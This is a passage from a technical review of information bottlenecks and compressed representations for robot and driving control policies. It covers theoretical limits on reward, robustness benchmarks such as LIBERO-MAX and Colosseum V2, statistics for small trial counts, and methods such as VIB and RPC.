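The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a policy cannot learn about each one separately and needs a summary. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) requires that when two histories have the same summary, every action leads to the same probabilities of the next observation and reward. Q-learning can converge under a weaker condition. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it converges if and only if situations with the same summary also have the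 same optimal action values (Q*).

Engineers usually give the policy a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) notes that such networks learn what to remember only as a by-product of reducing prediction error, and that they are not explicitly trained to recover the missing state.

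Memory also makes transfer harder to guarantee. If real and simulated segmentations differ in 2% of images, and these differences are independent, a record of ten segmentations contains at least one difference about 18% of the time. The total variation distance between real and simulated records is always at least as large as the distance between their latest entries.

### Limits that no policy can beat

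If the missing information cannot be recovered, better training will not help. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, an extension of an earlier conference paper by Majumdar and Pacelli, calculate how much reward a given sensor allows. Let R₀ be the best expected reward, between 0 and 1, for a policy that receives no observation. For a single decision, they prove that every policy satisfies

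expected reward ≤ D⁻¹(R₀ | I(o; s))

where D⁻¹(q | c) is the largest p between 0 and 1 for which

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ c

The expression on the left measures how far a success rate of p is from a success rate of q. The sensor's information limits how much a policy's reward can differ from what it could earn without the sensor. The same bound applies to a representation, with z in place of o.

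Suppose a car is left or right of centre equally often and receives a reward of 1 for steering the correct way and 0 otherwise. Without a sensor, its average reward is 0.5. A sensor that reports the correct side 80% of the time provides 0.278 bits of information about the car's position. The expression equals 0.278 at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, so no policy can average more than 0.8, which a policy that follows the sensor achieves. If a bottleneck lets through only 0.1 bits, the limit falls to about 0.68.

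The bound can show that a representation is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. Suppose the state also includes the sky, which is equally likely to be clear or overcast, and the representation contains only the sky. The representation then carries one bit of information about the state, so the bound allows a reward of 1, although the best policy earns 0.5. Defining s as the car's side of the lane, the only thing the reward depends on, fixes this case. The representation then carries no information about s, and the bound is 0.5.

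Some tasks need little information. In one of Majumdar and colleagues' examples, a robot must reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left, right and right again works from any starting position and earns a reward of 3.425 over five steps. With a completely uninformative sensor, their multi-step upper bound on reward is 3.5, which correctly indicates that a blind policy can do well.

They also compared depth sensors for a simulated robot that had to pass six obstacles by choosing one of ten paths. They computed, with 95% confidence, that no policy given distances along only five rays can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network that received 50 rays succeeded about 86% of the time. An engineer who reduced a depth map to five such distances could not recover the lost performance with a larger network or more training.

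The bound for many steps is often loose because it measures the sensor's information as if the robot were not responding to it. An uncontrolled car could be anywhere on the road, so a position sensor appears to provide a lot of information, but each reading reveals less when a good controller keeps the car near the centre. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) uses this fact to tighten the bound. Suppose someone claims that a controller has an average cost of 4. To achieve that, it would have to keep the car so close to its target that the sensor could provide at most, say, 3 bits. If the lowest possible cost with 3 bits is 6, no such controller can exist. The tightened bound is the cost at which the claimed cost equals the lowest cost possible with the information available.

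On a simple linear problem with moderate sensor noise, this method gave a lower bound of more than 80% of the known optimal cost. On a model of a steered car, its bound remained informative at every noise level tested, while a bound based on the uncontrolled car was uninformative. The methods in both papers require a mathematical model of the sensor, so a limit calculated for a camera at noon may not hold at dusk. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate models to future work.

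### Finding out what is missing

In simulation, engineers can train a second policy on the true state and compare its success rate with that of the policy trained on z. The gap between them combines several losses. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) distinguishes the loss caused by a coarse representation from the loss that sensor noise would cause even with unlimited representation capacity. In practice, engineers can roughly separate the two by training a third policy on raw observations. If the success rates were 95% with the true state, 85% with images and 60% with z, the representation would appear to account for 25 points of the 35-point gap.

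That estimate is reliable only if all three policies learned well. In the fruit game with random backgrounds, the policy trained directly on images performed poorly, although the images showed both the fruit and the gripper. An engineer who used that policy as the reference would have underestimated how much information the representations had lost.

Decoding is more specific. The engineer trains another network to predict a chosen variable from z, as Rakelly and colleagues did with the fruit and the gripper. A large error suggests that the encoder dropped the variable, although the decoder may be too weak. A small error shows that z contains the variable, but the policy may not use it.

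Rakelly and colleagues also trained value estimates directly on Q* values learned by a policy with access to the true game state. This removed the difficulty of learning values through trial and error, but policies based on the insufficient representations still did worse. Surprisingly, the errors in the estimated values were about the same for sufficient and insufficient representations, so average value error would have been a poor test of the representations. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few critical states changed the policy's actions.

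The most direct way to test whether missing information matters is to give the policy one missing input and measure how its performance changes. For example, adding a map of walkable ground helped Ai and colleagues' robot on grass. For a driving policy that sees only a segmentation of the road, the obvious inputs to restore are other vehicles and lane markings. For a compact code used in precise assembly, fine visual detail is a likely candidate. Restoring inputs one at a time can miss variables that are useful only in combination. Removing them one at a time can also mislead, because a needed variable looks unnecessary if the policy has a duplicate of it. Jong and Stone show that a policy can do without either copy while the other remains, but removing both can ruin it.

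### The next task

These tests are specific to a task, so a representation that passes them for one task may fail on the next. If the encoder drops colour and the robot must pick up the red cup from two that differ only in colour, no policy using that representation can succeed more than half the time.

The relevant variables can change even within one task. Jong and Stone studied a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Using a statistical test on data from 25 separate training runs, they found that the destination did not affect the best action while the passenger was waiting, but affected it almost everywhere once the passenger was on board. An encoder fitted only to the part of the task before pickup could omit the destination.

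Walsh and colleagues propose solving several training tasks and keeping every variable that matters in any of them. Their guarantees require many training tasks, and they warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient if there are few or the new task is unusual. In their example with four variables, an encoder that preserved only the best action kept one variable, and standard planning with it produced a poor policy on new tasks. An encoder that also preserved the best action's value kept two variables and led to optimal policies.

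The forward objective avoids the problem in theory, because it is sufficient for any reward that depends on the state. But it does so by keeping everything that is predictable, and Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would serve every task. If they are right, an encoder meant for all future tasks has to retain predictable nuisance factors, which a designer concerned with robustness wants to remove.

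More recent theory still starts from a specified task. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, exactly one smallest internal system can carry out a given policy. A new task generally requires a new policy, which may require a different system. Pacelli and Theodorou's limits also depend on a chosen cost function. They could still be useful when planning reuse, since an engineer with a model of the sensor can calculate the limit for the new task before training a policy.

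Another option is to give the encoder the instruction. If a robot might have to sort objects by any one of ten independent yes-or-no properties, an encoder given the instruction can pass on one bit per object instead of up to ten. This keeps the policy's input small, but the encoder must then handle instructions that were absent from its training. Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs often performed poorly when instructions changed.

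## How robustness under shift is measured

An engineer can confirm that a representation keeps what a task needs and still not know how well the policy will cope with a shift. That takes trials in changed conditions. The basic result is success under shift, the share of those trials in which the policy completes its task. Researchers compare it with success in normal conditions in two ways:

absolute drop = normal success − shifted success

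retention = shifted success / normal success

Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Normal success | Success under shift | Absolute drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 67% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 83% |
| C | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 88% |

A succeeds more often than B in both normal and shifted conditions, so it is the better choice for any mixture of the two, even though B looks more robust because it has a smaller drop and higher retention. C shows the trade that a bottleneck is supposed to offer. Its success rate is 5 points lower than A's in normal conditions and 15 points higher under shift, so C is the better choice if more than a quarter of its use takes place under shift.

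Drop and retention can also rank policies differently, because a policy that rarely succeeds has few points to lose. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen policies for simulated robot arms with and without a sudden change during the task. SmolVLA, a small VLA, had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but its success rate fell from 26.1% to 15.0%, so it retained only 58%. MolmoAct2 fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, a larger drop of 13.4 points, but retained 83%. Publishing both success rates avoids the problem, since readers can calculate the other measures from them.

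### Chance in small samples

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers commonly run only ten or twenty per condition. If a policy succeeds in all ten of ten trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 69% to 100%. The interval includes 70%, for example, because a policy with that success rate would succeed in all ten trials with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, and the interval excludes a rate only if the chance of such a good result is below 2.5%.

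When the true rate p is nearer the middle, the measured rate usually falls within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of it, where n is the number of trials. At p = 50% this is 22 points for 20 trials, 7 points for 200 and about 1 point for 8,000. Two policies that succeed in 16 and 12 out of 20 separate trials could easily be equally good.

These intervals account for chance variation between trials, but not between training runs. Two training runs of the same network can produce policies of different quality, and Zhang and colleagues note that their intervals exclude this variation. Thousands of trials with one trained copy of each design give a precise measurement of those two copies, but drawing conclusions about the designs requires several copies of each.

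### Running the same scene twice

Some scenes are harder than others, which adds noise when the normal and shifted trials use different scenes. Pairing the trials removes much of this noise. The researcher runs each scene once normally and once with the shift, then looks only at the scenes where the outcome changed. If the shift had no effect on average, changes from success to failure would be as likely as changes from failure to success. McNemar's test calculates the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

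For example, suppose a policy's successes fall from 80 to 70 in 100 scenes. If the two sets of scenes were unrelated, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. If the scenes were the same, and 12 changed from success to failure while 2 changed from failure to success, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. But pairing helps only if most outcomes stay the same. If 25 scenes had changed to failure and 15 to success, the probability would be about 15%.

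Pairing runs also reveals changes that cancel out in the success rate. In one test, *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a household robot policy in 80 simulated scenes, each with and without a slight turn of the camera. The success rate was identical, but four scenes changed from success to failure and four from failure to success. Both runs of a scene started with the same random seed, because the policy otherwise chose different actions even in identical conditions.

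For a bottleneck, this count is a more sensitive test than the success rate. If changing the wall colour leaves the encoder's output exactly the same, then in a repeatable simulator a policy with a fixed seed takes the same actions in both runs and reaches the same outcome. Even one changed outcome would therefore show that the colour had affected the encoder's output.

### Changes made before the robot starts

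Several current benchmarks extend LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies now succeed more than 90% of the time. LIBERO-Plus, on which *Ego Guidance* compared six encoders, has 10,030 variants of these tasks at five levels of difficulty. In each variant, all changes to the original task are in place before the robot moves.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 perturbations at three strengths to the images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, its motor commands, or the scene. Seven VLAs succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal trials and 40% to 63% of perturbed ones. Their ranking also changed. AVA-VLA was 1 percentage point ahead of CogACT in normal trials but almost 9 points behind it in perturbed ones.

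Covering part of the image did the most damage in LIBERO-MOR, leaving policies with an average of 33% of their normal success, and adding irrelevant objects did the least, leaving 78%. Motion blur left one policy with 2% of its normal success and another with 69%, so the average over policies is a poor predictor of how any one of them performs. The overall score also depends on the mix of perturbations. Ten of the 22 affect images, so the benchmark would favour a policy with a good visual encoder more than a benchmark made up mostly of delayed motor commands would.

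In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms, then applied 19 perturbations. The policies were π0.5, a large pretrained VLA, and ACT, a much smaller network trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations. On tasks where the policy normally succeeded at least 10% of the time, visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points and π0.5's by 8 to 10. But π0.5's success rate also had less room to fall, because its normal average over all tasks was 21% with one arm and 13% with two, compared with 29% and 45% for ACT.

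ACT's success hardly changed when its instructions were paraphrased, replaced with random words or removed. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its instructions, which presumably works because the scene shows which task to do. This kind of robustness isn't useful, since a policy that ignores instructions can't follow new ones. When the robot was instead given the instruction for a different task, π0.5 lost 88% of its normal success with two arms. If success is still judged on the original task, a policy that follows the new instruction fails, so a large loss here may even be a good sign.

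They also repeated five tasks on a real arm with ACT, under seven conditions, with 20 trials for each combination. Simulated success explained only about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). Retention averaged over the tasks transferred better, differing by 12 points on average between simulation and reality. With so few trials, some of the disagreement must be due to chance.

RoboCasa-Shift changes the lighting, camera angle, robot's starting position or image sharpness in multi-stage household tasks. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that the policy completed in at least 12 of 20 normal trials. This left 4 of the 16 tasks and one policy, since two others almost never succeeded even without a shift. The screening prevents a policy's inability to do a task from being mistaken for sensitivity to the shift, but it leaves the hardest tasks untested.

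They also recorded the first stage the robot failed to complete. A moderate camera turn and a mild blur each lowered performance by 18.8 points, but 19% of the failures caused by the camera turn came at the first stage, compared with 36% for blur. An early failure suggests that the robot could not find the object, while a later one may mean that it placed the object imprecisely. These percentages are consistent with 4 of 21 failures and 8 of 22, so the difference could be due to chance.

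### Changes made while the robot is acting

A shift that begins mid-task poses a different problem, because the robot has already made some progress and may be following an outdated plan. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it acts. The average success rates of 17 policies ranged from 34% to 71% under the first set and from 35% to 82% under the second. The same four policies did best under both sets, but the effect of a particular change could depend heavily on its timing. LingBot-VA, which predicts video as well as actions, succeeded 6% of the time when the camera had moved before the start and 61% when it moved mid-task. When the receiving object's position changed instead, the policy succeeded 57% of the time if the change came before the start and 29% if it came mid-task.

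In some preliminary tests, policies repeated their usual movements even when the target object was missing, or reached for the place where it had stood in training. Such a policy may be insensitive to nuisance factors for the same reason it is insensitive to the target.

LIBERO-MAX better isolates the effect of a mid-task change. Each test is a pair of runs in the same scene, and the robot performs the same actions in both until its gripper comes near the object. One run then continues normally, while one of eight events occurs in the other. Each event has 1,000 pairs, most built from LIBERO-Plus scenes. The averages below are simple means over the fourteen policies, and a negative loss is a gain.

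| Event | Average loss in points | Range across policies | Must the robot's plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 39.9 | 23.9 to 52.5 | Yes |
| Image noise with part of the view covered | 29.7 | 17.3 to 67.9 | No |
| Destination moves | 27.9 | 13.8 to 52.4 | Yes |
| Camera moves | 25.8 | −0.9 to 55.9 | No |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 11.8 | 3.5 to 26.3 | No |
| Obstacle appears | 4.5 | 1.8 to 8.3 | Yes |
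| Colours change | 4.0 | 0.0 to 24.4 | No |
| Lighting changes | 1.3 | −0.7 to 7.6 | No |

Moving the target hurt 11 of the 14 policies most. A representation that removes only appearance cannot help there, because the robot has to know the new position and act on it. Such a representation can help with the changes in the last two rows of the table, where most of these policies have only a few points to regain. It could help DiT4DiT more, since that policy lost 24 points when the colours changed.

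A set of tracked keypoints, by contrast, would give the policy the target's new position if the tracker kept up. The policy would still have to adjust its reach, which it may never have learned to do if objects stood still in all its demonstrations.

Factors other than representation probably contribute to these losses. Many policies plan several actions at a time, and in the six policies for which Zhang and colleagues had detailed records, the robot carried out an average of two to seven previously planned actions after the event before it received a new image. When they varied how often four policies received a new image, success was still lower with the event than without it at every setting. Their human check that the changed tasks remain feasible is also incomplete, so a few failures may have been unavoidable.

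### A driving study that separates the factors

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe each driving environment by five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained most of their policies on 14 recorded drives in the countryside on dry summer days with cars. They tested the policies in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders recorded drives so that a policy can steer through them. The test environments differed from the training environment in one, two or three factors. A run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and counted as a success if the car completed it without a serious error.

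Some policies learned directly from images, using either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Others fed the output of a frozen encoder to a small transformer. The encoders were DINO (trained on unlabeled images), CLIP (trained on captioned images), and BLIP-2 (which links an image encoder to a language model).

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
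|---|---|---|---|
| Image, convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Image, transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Last 16 images, transformer | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Frozen DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Frozen CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Frozen BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Policies with frozen features did much better at every level. At two changes, only the BLIP-2 policy stayed above about 85%, although Mallak and Maalouf state that these policies do so under two or three changes. They also describe the policies with 16 images as more resilient to the first change. After one change, the 16-image transformer retained 99% of its normal success, while the single-image transformer retained 63%. But the 16-image transformer's normal success was only 61%, compared with 100% for the single-image transformer, and it did slightly worse under shift.

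Moving from countryside to city and from day to night each reduced success by about 31% on average across policies. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and light rain reduced it by 7%. Changing the season reduced it by between 10% (summer to autumn) and 85% (autumn to spring). The 85% figure needs cautious interpretation because the only autumn-trained policy the paper describes learned from a single drive.

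The effects of combined changes were not additive. Changing the setting to a city and the time to night together reduced success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, possibly because street lighting makes edges visible again. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%. With the BLIP-2 features, success was 60.6% in the city on a dry day, 80.7% in city rain and 84.8% in the city at night. A policy invariant to rain would have done equally well on the same streets wet and dry, but scenes built from recordings may show different streets in different weather, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the weather from that of the road.

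Those city results also explain the odd rise in the table from two changes to three. The BLIP-2 averages come from five environments with one change, seven with two changes and three with three changes. One of the last three is a snowy country road, where the policy succeeded 98.7% of the time. Each average therefore depends on which environments are in the group as well as on the number of changes. The overall BLIP-2 average of 88.5% also does not show the failures in the dry daytime city.

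Results also depended on which drives were used for training. With five drives each, transformers that learned from images averaged 52.4% in unfamiliar environments after training in summer, 50.9% after winter and 45.4% after spring. The paper attributes a gain of 11.8 points to increasing the number of drives from 5 to 14, but it compares 5 spring drives with 14 summer ones. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points. Adding night drives to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its success in the dry daytime city from 60.6% to 70.1% and lowered it in the original environment from 100% to 98.3%.

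These results are good evidence for large pretrained encoders but weak evidence for bottlenecks. The frozen encoders describe every image patch in detail, so they only loosely restrict the policy's input. They were also trained on large image collections, which probably include many city streets and night scenes. The best of them, BLIP-2, is too slow for a real car. It took about 2.4 seconds per decision, and the simulated camera would produce about 70 frames in that time.

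### What a fair test of a bottleneck needs

To isolate the effect of a bottleneck, a researcher has to compare policies that differ only in that bottleneck. They should have the same demonstrations, policy network size and amount of training. The two policies in *Colosseum V2* learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task but differed in several other ways. π0.5 had extensive pretraining, a visual encoder of about 400 million parameters compared with 11 million for ACT, and training batches of 4 examples instead of 256. Any of these differences could have contributed to π0.5's smaller losses under visual shifts.

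The encoder should not be trained on the test conditions. If it learned from night scenes and the baseline policy did not, the comparison measures the value of extra data. When a pretrained encoder is unavoidable, a useful control is a second policy that receives both the encoder's output and the raw image. Both policies benefit from the pretraining, but only the first is restricted to the encoder's output. If the restricted policy does better under shift, the restriction itself probably helped.

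The shifts should affect both the nuisance factors and the information that the representation retains. A test of a policy that acts on depth maps could repaint the walls, which should make no difference, and move the cup, which should change the robot's reach. It should also add errors to the depth map, because a policy with few inputs has little else to rely on when one is wrong. In LIBERO-MOR, average retention was 39% with noise in the robot's reading of its gripper position, the second-worst result of the 22 perturbations, although this reading consists of just a few numbers.

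| Test | Are the compared policies matched? | Is the encoder new to the test conditions? | Which needed information changes? | Are normal and shifted runs paired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum V2 | Same demonstrations, different training | Not controlled | Object size and starting position | No pairing described |
| LIBERO-MOR | No | Not controlled | Joint and gripper readings, part of the instruction | Yes |
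| RoboCasa-Shift | Only one policy | Not controlled | Robot's starting position | Yes |
| LIBERO-MAX | No | Not controlled | Target, destination and obstacles | Yes, with the same actions until the event |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0 | No | Not controlled | Positions of objects, robot's state | Same tasks |
| Driving study | Same drives for the main comparison | No, for the frozen encoders | Road scene and other road users | Between policies only |

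All six benchmarks include nuisance factors such as lighting. They lack a matched pair of policies, one with a bottleneck and one without, but researchers can supply that themselves. LIBERO-MAX has a reduced version with 800 pairs of runs, and its results for all fourteen policies were within 2.4 points of the full benchmark's. Testing five trained copies of each policy in the matched pair on the reduced version would take 16,000 simulated runs, as many as the full benchmark requires for a single policy.

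## Experiments with compression in reinforcement learning

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups used reinforcement learning to train policies with and without a limit on bits, and compared them in new conditions. The problems were smaller than the benchmarks of 2026. Most of the methods build on the variational information bottleneck (VIB), a trainable approximation of the information bottleneck.

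### What the penalty measures

A VIB encoder is noisy. For each observation o it produces a mean and a standard deviation, and z is a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. The information that z carries about o is

I(o; z) = average over o of KL(p(z | o) ‖ p(z))

Here p(z | o) is the distribution of z for one image, and p(z) is its average over all the images the policy might receive. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(p/q) over values drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

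Calculating p(z) exactly would mean running the encoder on every possible image. The VIB therefore replaces p(z) with a fixed distribution q(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The effect of this replacement follows from splitting the logarithm:

log(p(z | o) / q(z)) = log(p(z | o) / p(z)) + log(p(z) / q(z))

Averaging both sides gives

average KL(p(z | o) ‖ q(z)) = I(o; z) + KL(p(z) ‖ q(z))

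The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information. If the penalty is 2 bits, the policy takes at most 2 bits from each observation on average.

When z is a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty in bits for one observation is

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2)

Suppose the encoder encodes the car's side of the lane with μ = 1 for right and μ = −1 for left, and σ = 0.5 in both cases. The penalty is 1.18 bits. The true information is about 0.91 bits, slightly less than one because the noise sometimes makes the two sides hard to tell apart. The remaining 0.27 bits come from using q instead of p. The encoder needs noise because the penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

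For a prediction task, the full VIB objective is to minimise

average of −log π(a | z) + β × KL(p(z | o) ‖ q(z))

The first term is small when the policy π gives the right action a high probability, and β sets the penalty per bit. In reinforcement learning the agent is not told the right action, so the first term has to come from the reward.

### Controlling the noise

Igl and colleagues built the penalty into an actor-critic method. Such methods train a policy (the actor) together with a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. If an action turns out better than the critic expected, training makes that action more likely, in proportion to the surplus, known as the advantage. Igl and colleagues treat this as a prediction task in which the actions taken are the labels and the advantages are their weights. They then minimise

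actor loss + critic loss − bonus for varied actions + β × KL

with a weight on each of the middle terms. Both the actor and the critic receive z.

The encoder's noise causes three problems that don't arise in ordinary prediction. It can trigger a bad action that ends the episode early, so training gets no data from the steps that would have followed. It also makes the critic's estimates erratic. Finally, the method learns from data that a slightly older version of the policy collected, and it corrects for the difference with a ratio of action probabilities. This ratio varies more if the two versions receive different noise.

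Their remedy, selective noise injection, uses the mean of z instead of a random draw when collecting data and when running the critic. The policy update is a mixture:

λ × (update without noise) + (1 − λ) × (update with noise)

At λ = 1 the policy trains without noise, and the penalty only pulls the means towards zero. On the game CoinRun, λ = 0.5 worked better, which suggests that the noise itself helped. But the policy collects its data using exact means, and the limit on bits doesn't strictly apply to them, so the penalty describes the noisy version of the policy better than the version that acts.

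They first tested the VIB on an artificial classification problem in which two cues indicated the right answer during training, but only one remained in the test data. Networks trained with the VIB relied on the lasting cue more than networks trained with dropout, weight decay or no regularisation, especially when there were few training examples. The number of versions of the misleading cue varied, so it was usually less general than the lasting one. Compression does not help in this way against a shortcut that is simple and more informative than the cause, as the example of the coloured background showed.

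In the next test, Multiroom, a robot must open doors and reach a goal in a grid of one to three connected rooms. Policies trained with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. The other methods solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. Every episode had a new random layout in both training and evaluation, so these results show that compression helped the policy learn from varied data, but they don't measure robustness to a distribution shift.

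In the platform game CoinRun, policies were trained on 500 levels and then tested on new levels of the highest difficulty. In one comparison, all policies also used weight decay, which keeps network weights small, and augmentation, which covered random patches of the images with colour. The bottleneck with selective noise performed best, while dropout and batch normalisation lowered performance. Each result comes from only three training runs. Without weight decay and augmentation, the bottleneck sped up learning but did not prevent overfitting, and performance on new levels eventually declined as training continued.

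### Compressing the state instead of the image

Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, put a price on different information. Their objective is to minimise

β × expected cost + sum over time of I(s; z)

Here, s is the true state, and β multiplies the cost, so a larger β means weaker compression. The encoder computes z from the current observation and the previous z, and the policy receives only z. Training requires access to the true state, which a simulator can provide.

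This choice affects how to interpret their tests. In one task a robot catches a ball, and the state consists of the positions and speeds of the robot and the ball. A code that recorded only the colour of the wall would incur no penalty, because the wall isn't part of the state. The objective therefore doesn't directly train the encoder to ignore the wall. It does push the policy to depend less on the camera images, so misleading changes in those images have less effect on its actions.

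An ordinary policy gradient estimates how the expected cost changes with the network's weights:

average of (sum over time of ∇ log π(a | z)) × total cost

Pacelli and Majumdar use the same formula for the encoder, treating its random code as if it were an action. They then add the gradient of an information estimate. For each time step, a separate network F learns to score pairs of state and code, giving high scores to pairs that occurred together and low scores to shuffled ones. The estimate, in natural units, is

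average of F over true pairs − ln(average of e^F over shuffled pairs)

With exact averages, this is a lower bound on the true information for any choice of F, whereas the VIB penalty is an upper bound. A low value may mean that the code contains little information or that F failed to detect it. The researchers acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee requires an overestimate.

That guarantee also does not show that using less information is safer. It bounds the cost after a shift by a risk-weighted version of the training cost plus the information in z, but it covers only shifts whose size, measured by KL divergence, is below a limit proportional to that same information. As the information approaches zero, the bound becomes tighter but applies only to smaller and smaller shifts.

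Pacelli and Majumdar's first experiment is a version of the lava task, with a 5-metre track between a wall and the lava and five steps to reach a target. The ordinary policy drives straight to the target, while the compressed one moves nearly blind, into the wall and then a fixed distance back. In training conditions, the ordinary policy had an average cost of 31.0 and the compressed one 36.2. When they raised the variance of the sensor noise from 0.0001 to 1, the ordinary policy's cost rose to 172.4 and the compressed one's to 37.4.

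In the ball-catching task, the policies received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and were trained in front of a red brick wall. The table gives the average final distance between the robot and the ball. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Ordinary policy | Compressed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Pixel noise, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
| Pixel noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
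| Background 1 | 1.83 m | 1.23 m |
| Background 2 | 2.14 m | 0.80 m |
| Background 3 | 1.39 m | 0.26 m |
| Background 4 | 0.95 m | 0.28 m |
| Background 5 | 0.82 m | 0.37 m |
| Background 6 | 2.08 m | about 1.66 m |
| Background 7 (reddish) | 0.09 m | 0.15 m |

For background 6, the paper gives the compressed policy's distance as 0.166 metres, but the cost beside it implies 1.66 metres, so the printed distance is probably an error.

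The compressed policy misses the ball by twice as much as the ordinary policy in training, but by much less in most of the altered scenes. On backgrounds 1 and 6, it still does worse than a robot that never moves, as does the ordinary policy on four of the seven backgrounds. The ball starts at the same place with the same speed every time, so by the paper's equations it always lands at 0.5 metres along the track. Since the robot starts anywhere between −2 and 2 metres, a motionless one would end up 1.06 metres from the ball on average.

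The third experiment tests the method more directly. A simulated arm lifts a mug using a depth image, and the state includes the mug's rotation, so here the objective does penalize information about a variable that is mostly a nuisance factor. An ordinary policy and a compressed one were both trained with rotations of up to 45 degrees either way. In training conditions, the ordinary policy failed in 10.7% of attempts and the compressed one in 9.4%. The rates rose to 18.2% and 13.2% when any rotation was allowed, and to 36.7% and 35.8% when the mug could instead stand farther from its usual position. Compression therefore helped with changes in rotation, which matters little to the task, but gave almost no benefit with changes in position, which the arm has to know.

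In the ball and mug tasks, the compressed policy started as a copy of the trained ordinary policy and then trained for longer. The extra training could account for some of the difference, though probably not for a gap as large as the one under heavy pixel noise. However, Pacelli and Majumdar chose the amount of compression without looking at the test conditions, by taking the policy with the lowest information estimate among those whose training cost stayed below a set limit.

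### Paying only for surprises

The VIB charges for each observation separately. If a car is in the same place in its lane for ten images, it pays for that position ten times. Robust predictable control (RPC), the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, charges for the sequence as a whole and so avoids paying repeatedly for what the policy could have foreseen. It has three parts:

1. An encoder φ(z | s) turns the current observation into a distribution over codes. The tasks are fully observed, so s stands for both state and observation.
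2. A predictor m estimates the distribution of the next code from the current code and action.
3. A policy chooses the action from the current code.

RPC replaces the VIB's fixed distribution q with the predictor. It then trains all three parts to maximise an altered reward:

r + λ × (log m(next z | z, a) − log φ(next z | next s))

Here λ is the penalty per bit. The term −log φ penalizes detail in the new code, and log m offsets the penalty for detail the model had already predicted.

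Suppose the code is one of eight positions in the lane and the encoder always outputs the correct one, so log φ is zero. Without prediction, each position has probability 1/8 and each step uses 3 bits. If the predictor gives the correct next position a probability of 0.9, the step uses only 0.15 bits. If overtaking makes the next position unpredictable for ten steps, it uses about 28.5 extra bits. With a penalty of 0.1 units of reward per bit, overtaking is worthwhile only if it earns at least 2.85 units more than staying behind.

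During training, the penalty per bit rises when the policy exceeds its limit on bits and falls when the policy uses fewer. A critic estimates future altered reward. It receives the full state because the limit applies only to the policy and the critic isn't needed after training.

RPC changes where the policy goes as well as what it perceives. In a simulated driving task, compressed policies overtook fewer cars. In a second task, where overtaking was disabled, the policy used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and the compressed version kept more than 30 metres away. A walking robot with a compressed policy took longer steps because each contact with the ground required many bits.

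On the simulated robot Walker, with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC earned a return of 3,562. A VIB with a recurrent network earned 1,978, and two VIBs without memory earned around 530. The recurrent network could in theory have learned the same predictions, but Eysenbach and colleagues suspect it was harder to train. These figures compare the methods at the same number of bits in the training environment, so they are evidence of efficient compression, not robustness.

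The robustness tests used simulated robots that receive measurements of their own bodies, such as joint angles, instead of images. In the first test, observations went missing at random, and RPC used its predictor to fill the gaps. With no observations missing, RPC performed about as well as the alternatives, which included ordinary policies with a separately trained predictor. As more observations went missing, RPC did better than the alternatives. None of the methods had trained with gaps.

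Lemma 5.2 doesn't explain this result. It limits the loss without any observations to R_max × √(C/2), where R_max is the largest possible return. At 0.3 bits per step over about 100 steps, C is 30 and the bound is 3.9 × R_max, or 3.2 × R_max after converting bits to the natural units used in the proof. If rewards are never negative, a policy cannot lose more than R_max, so the bound is uninformative at this setting. At the limits in the missing-data test, 0.1 and 3 bits per step, the bound is about 2.2 and 12 times R_max before conversion.

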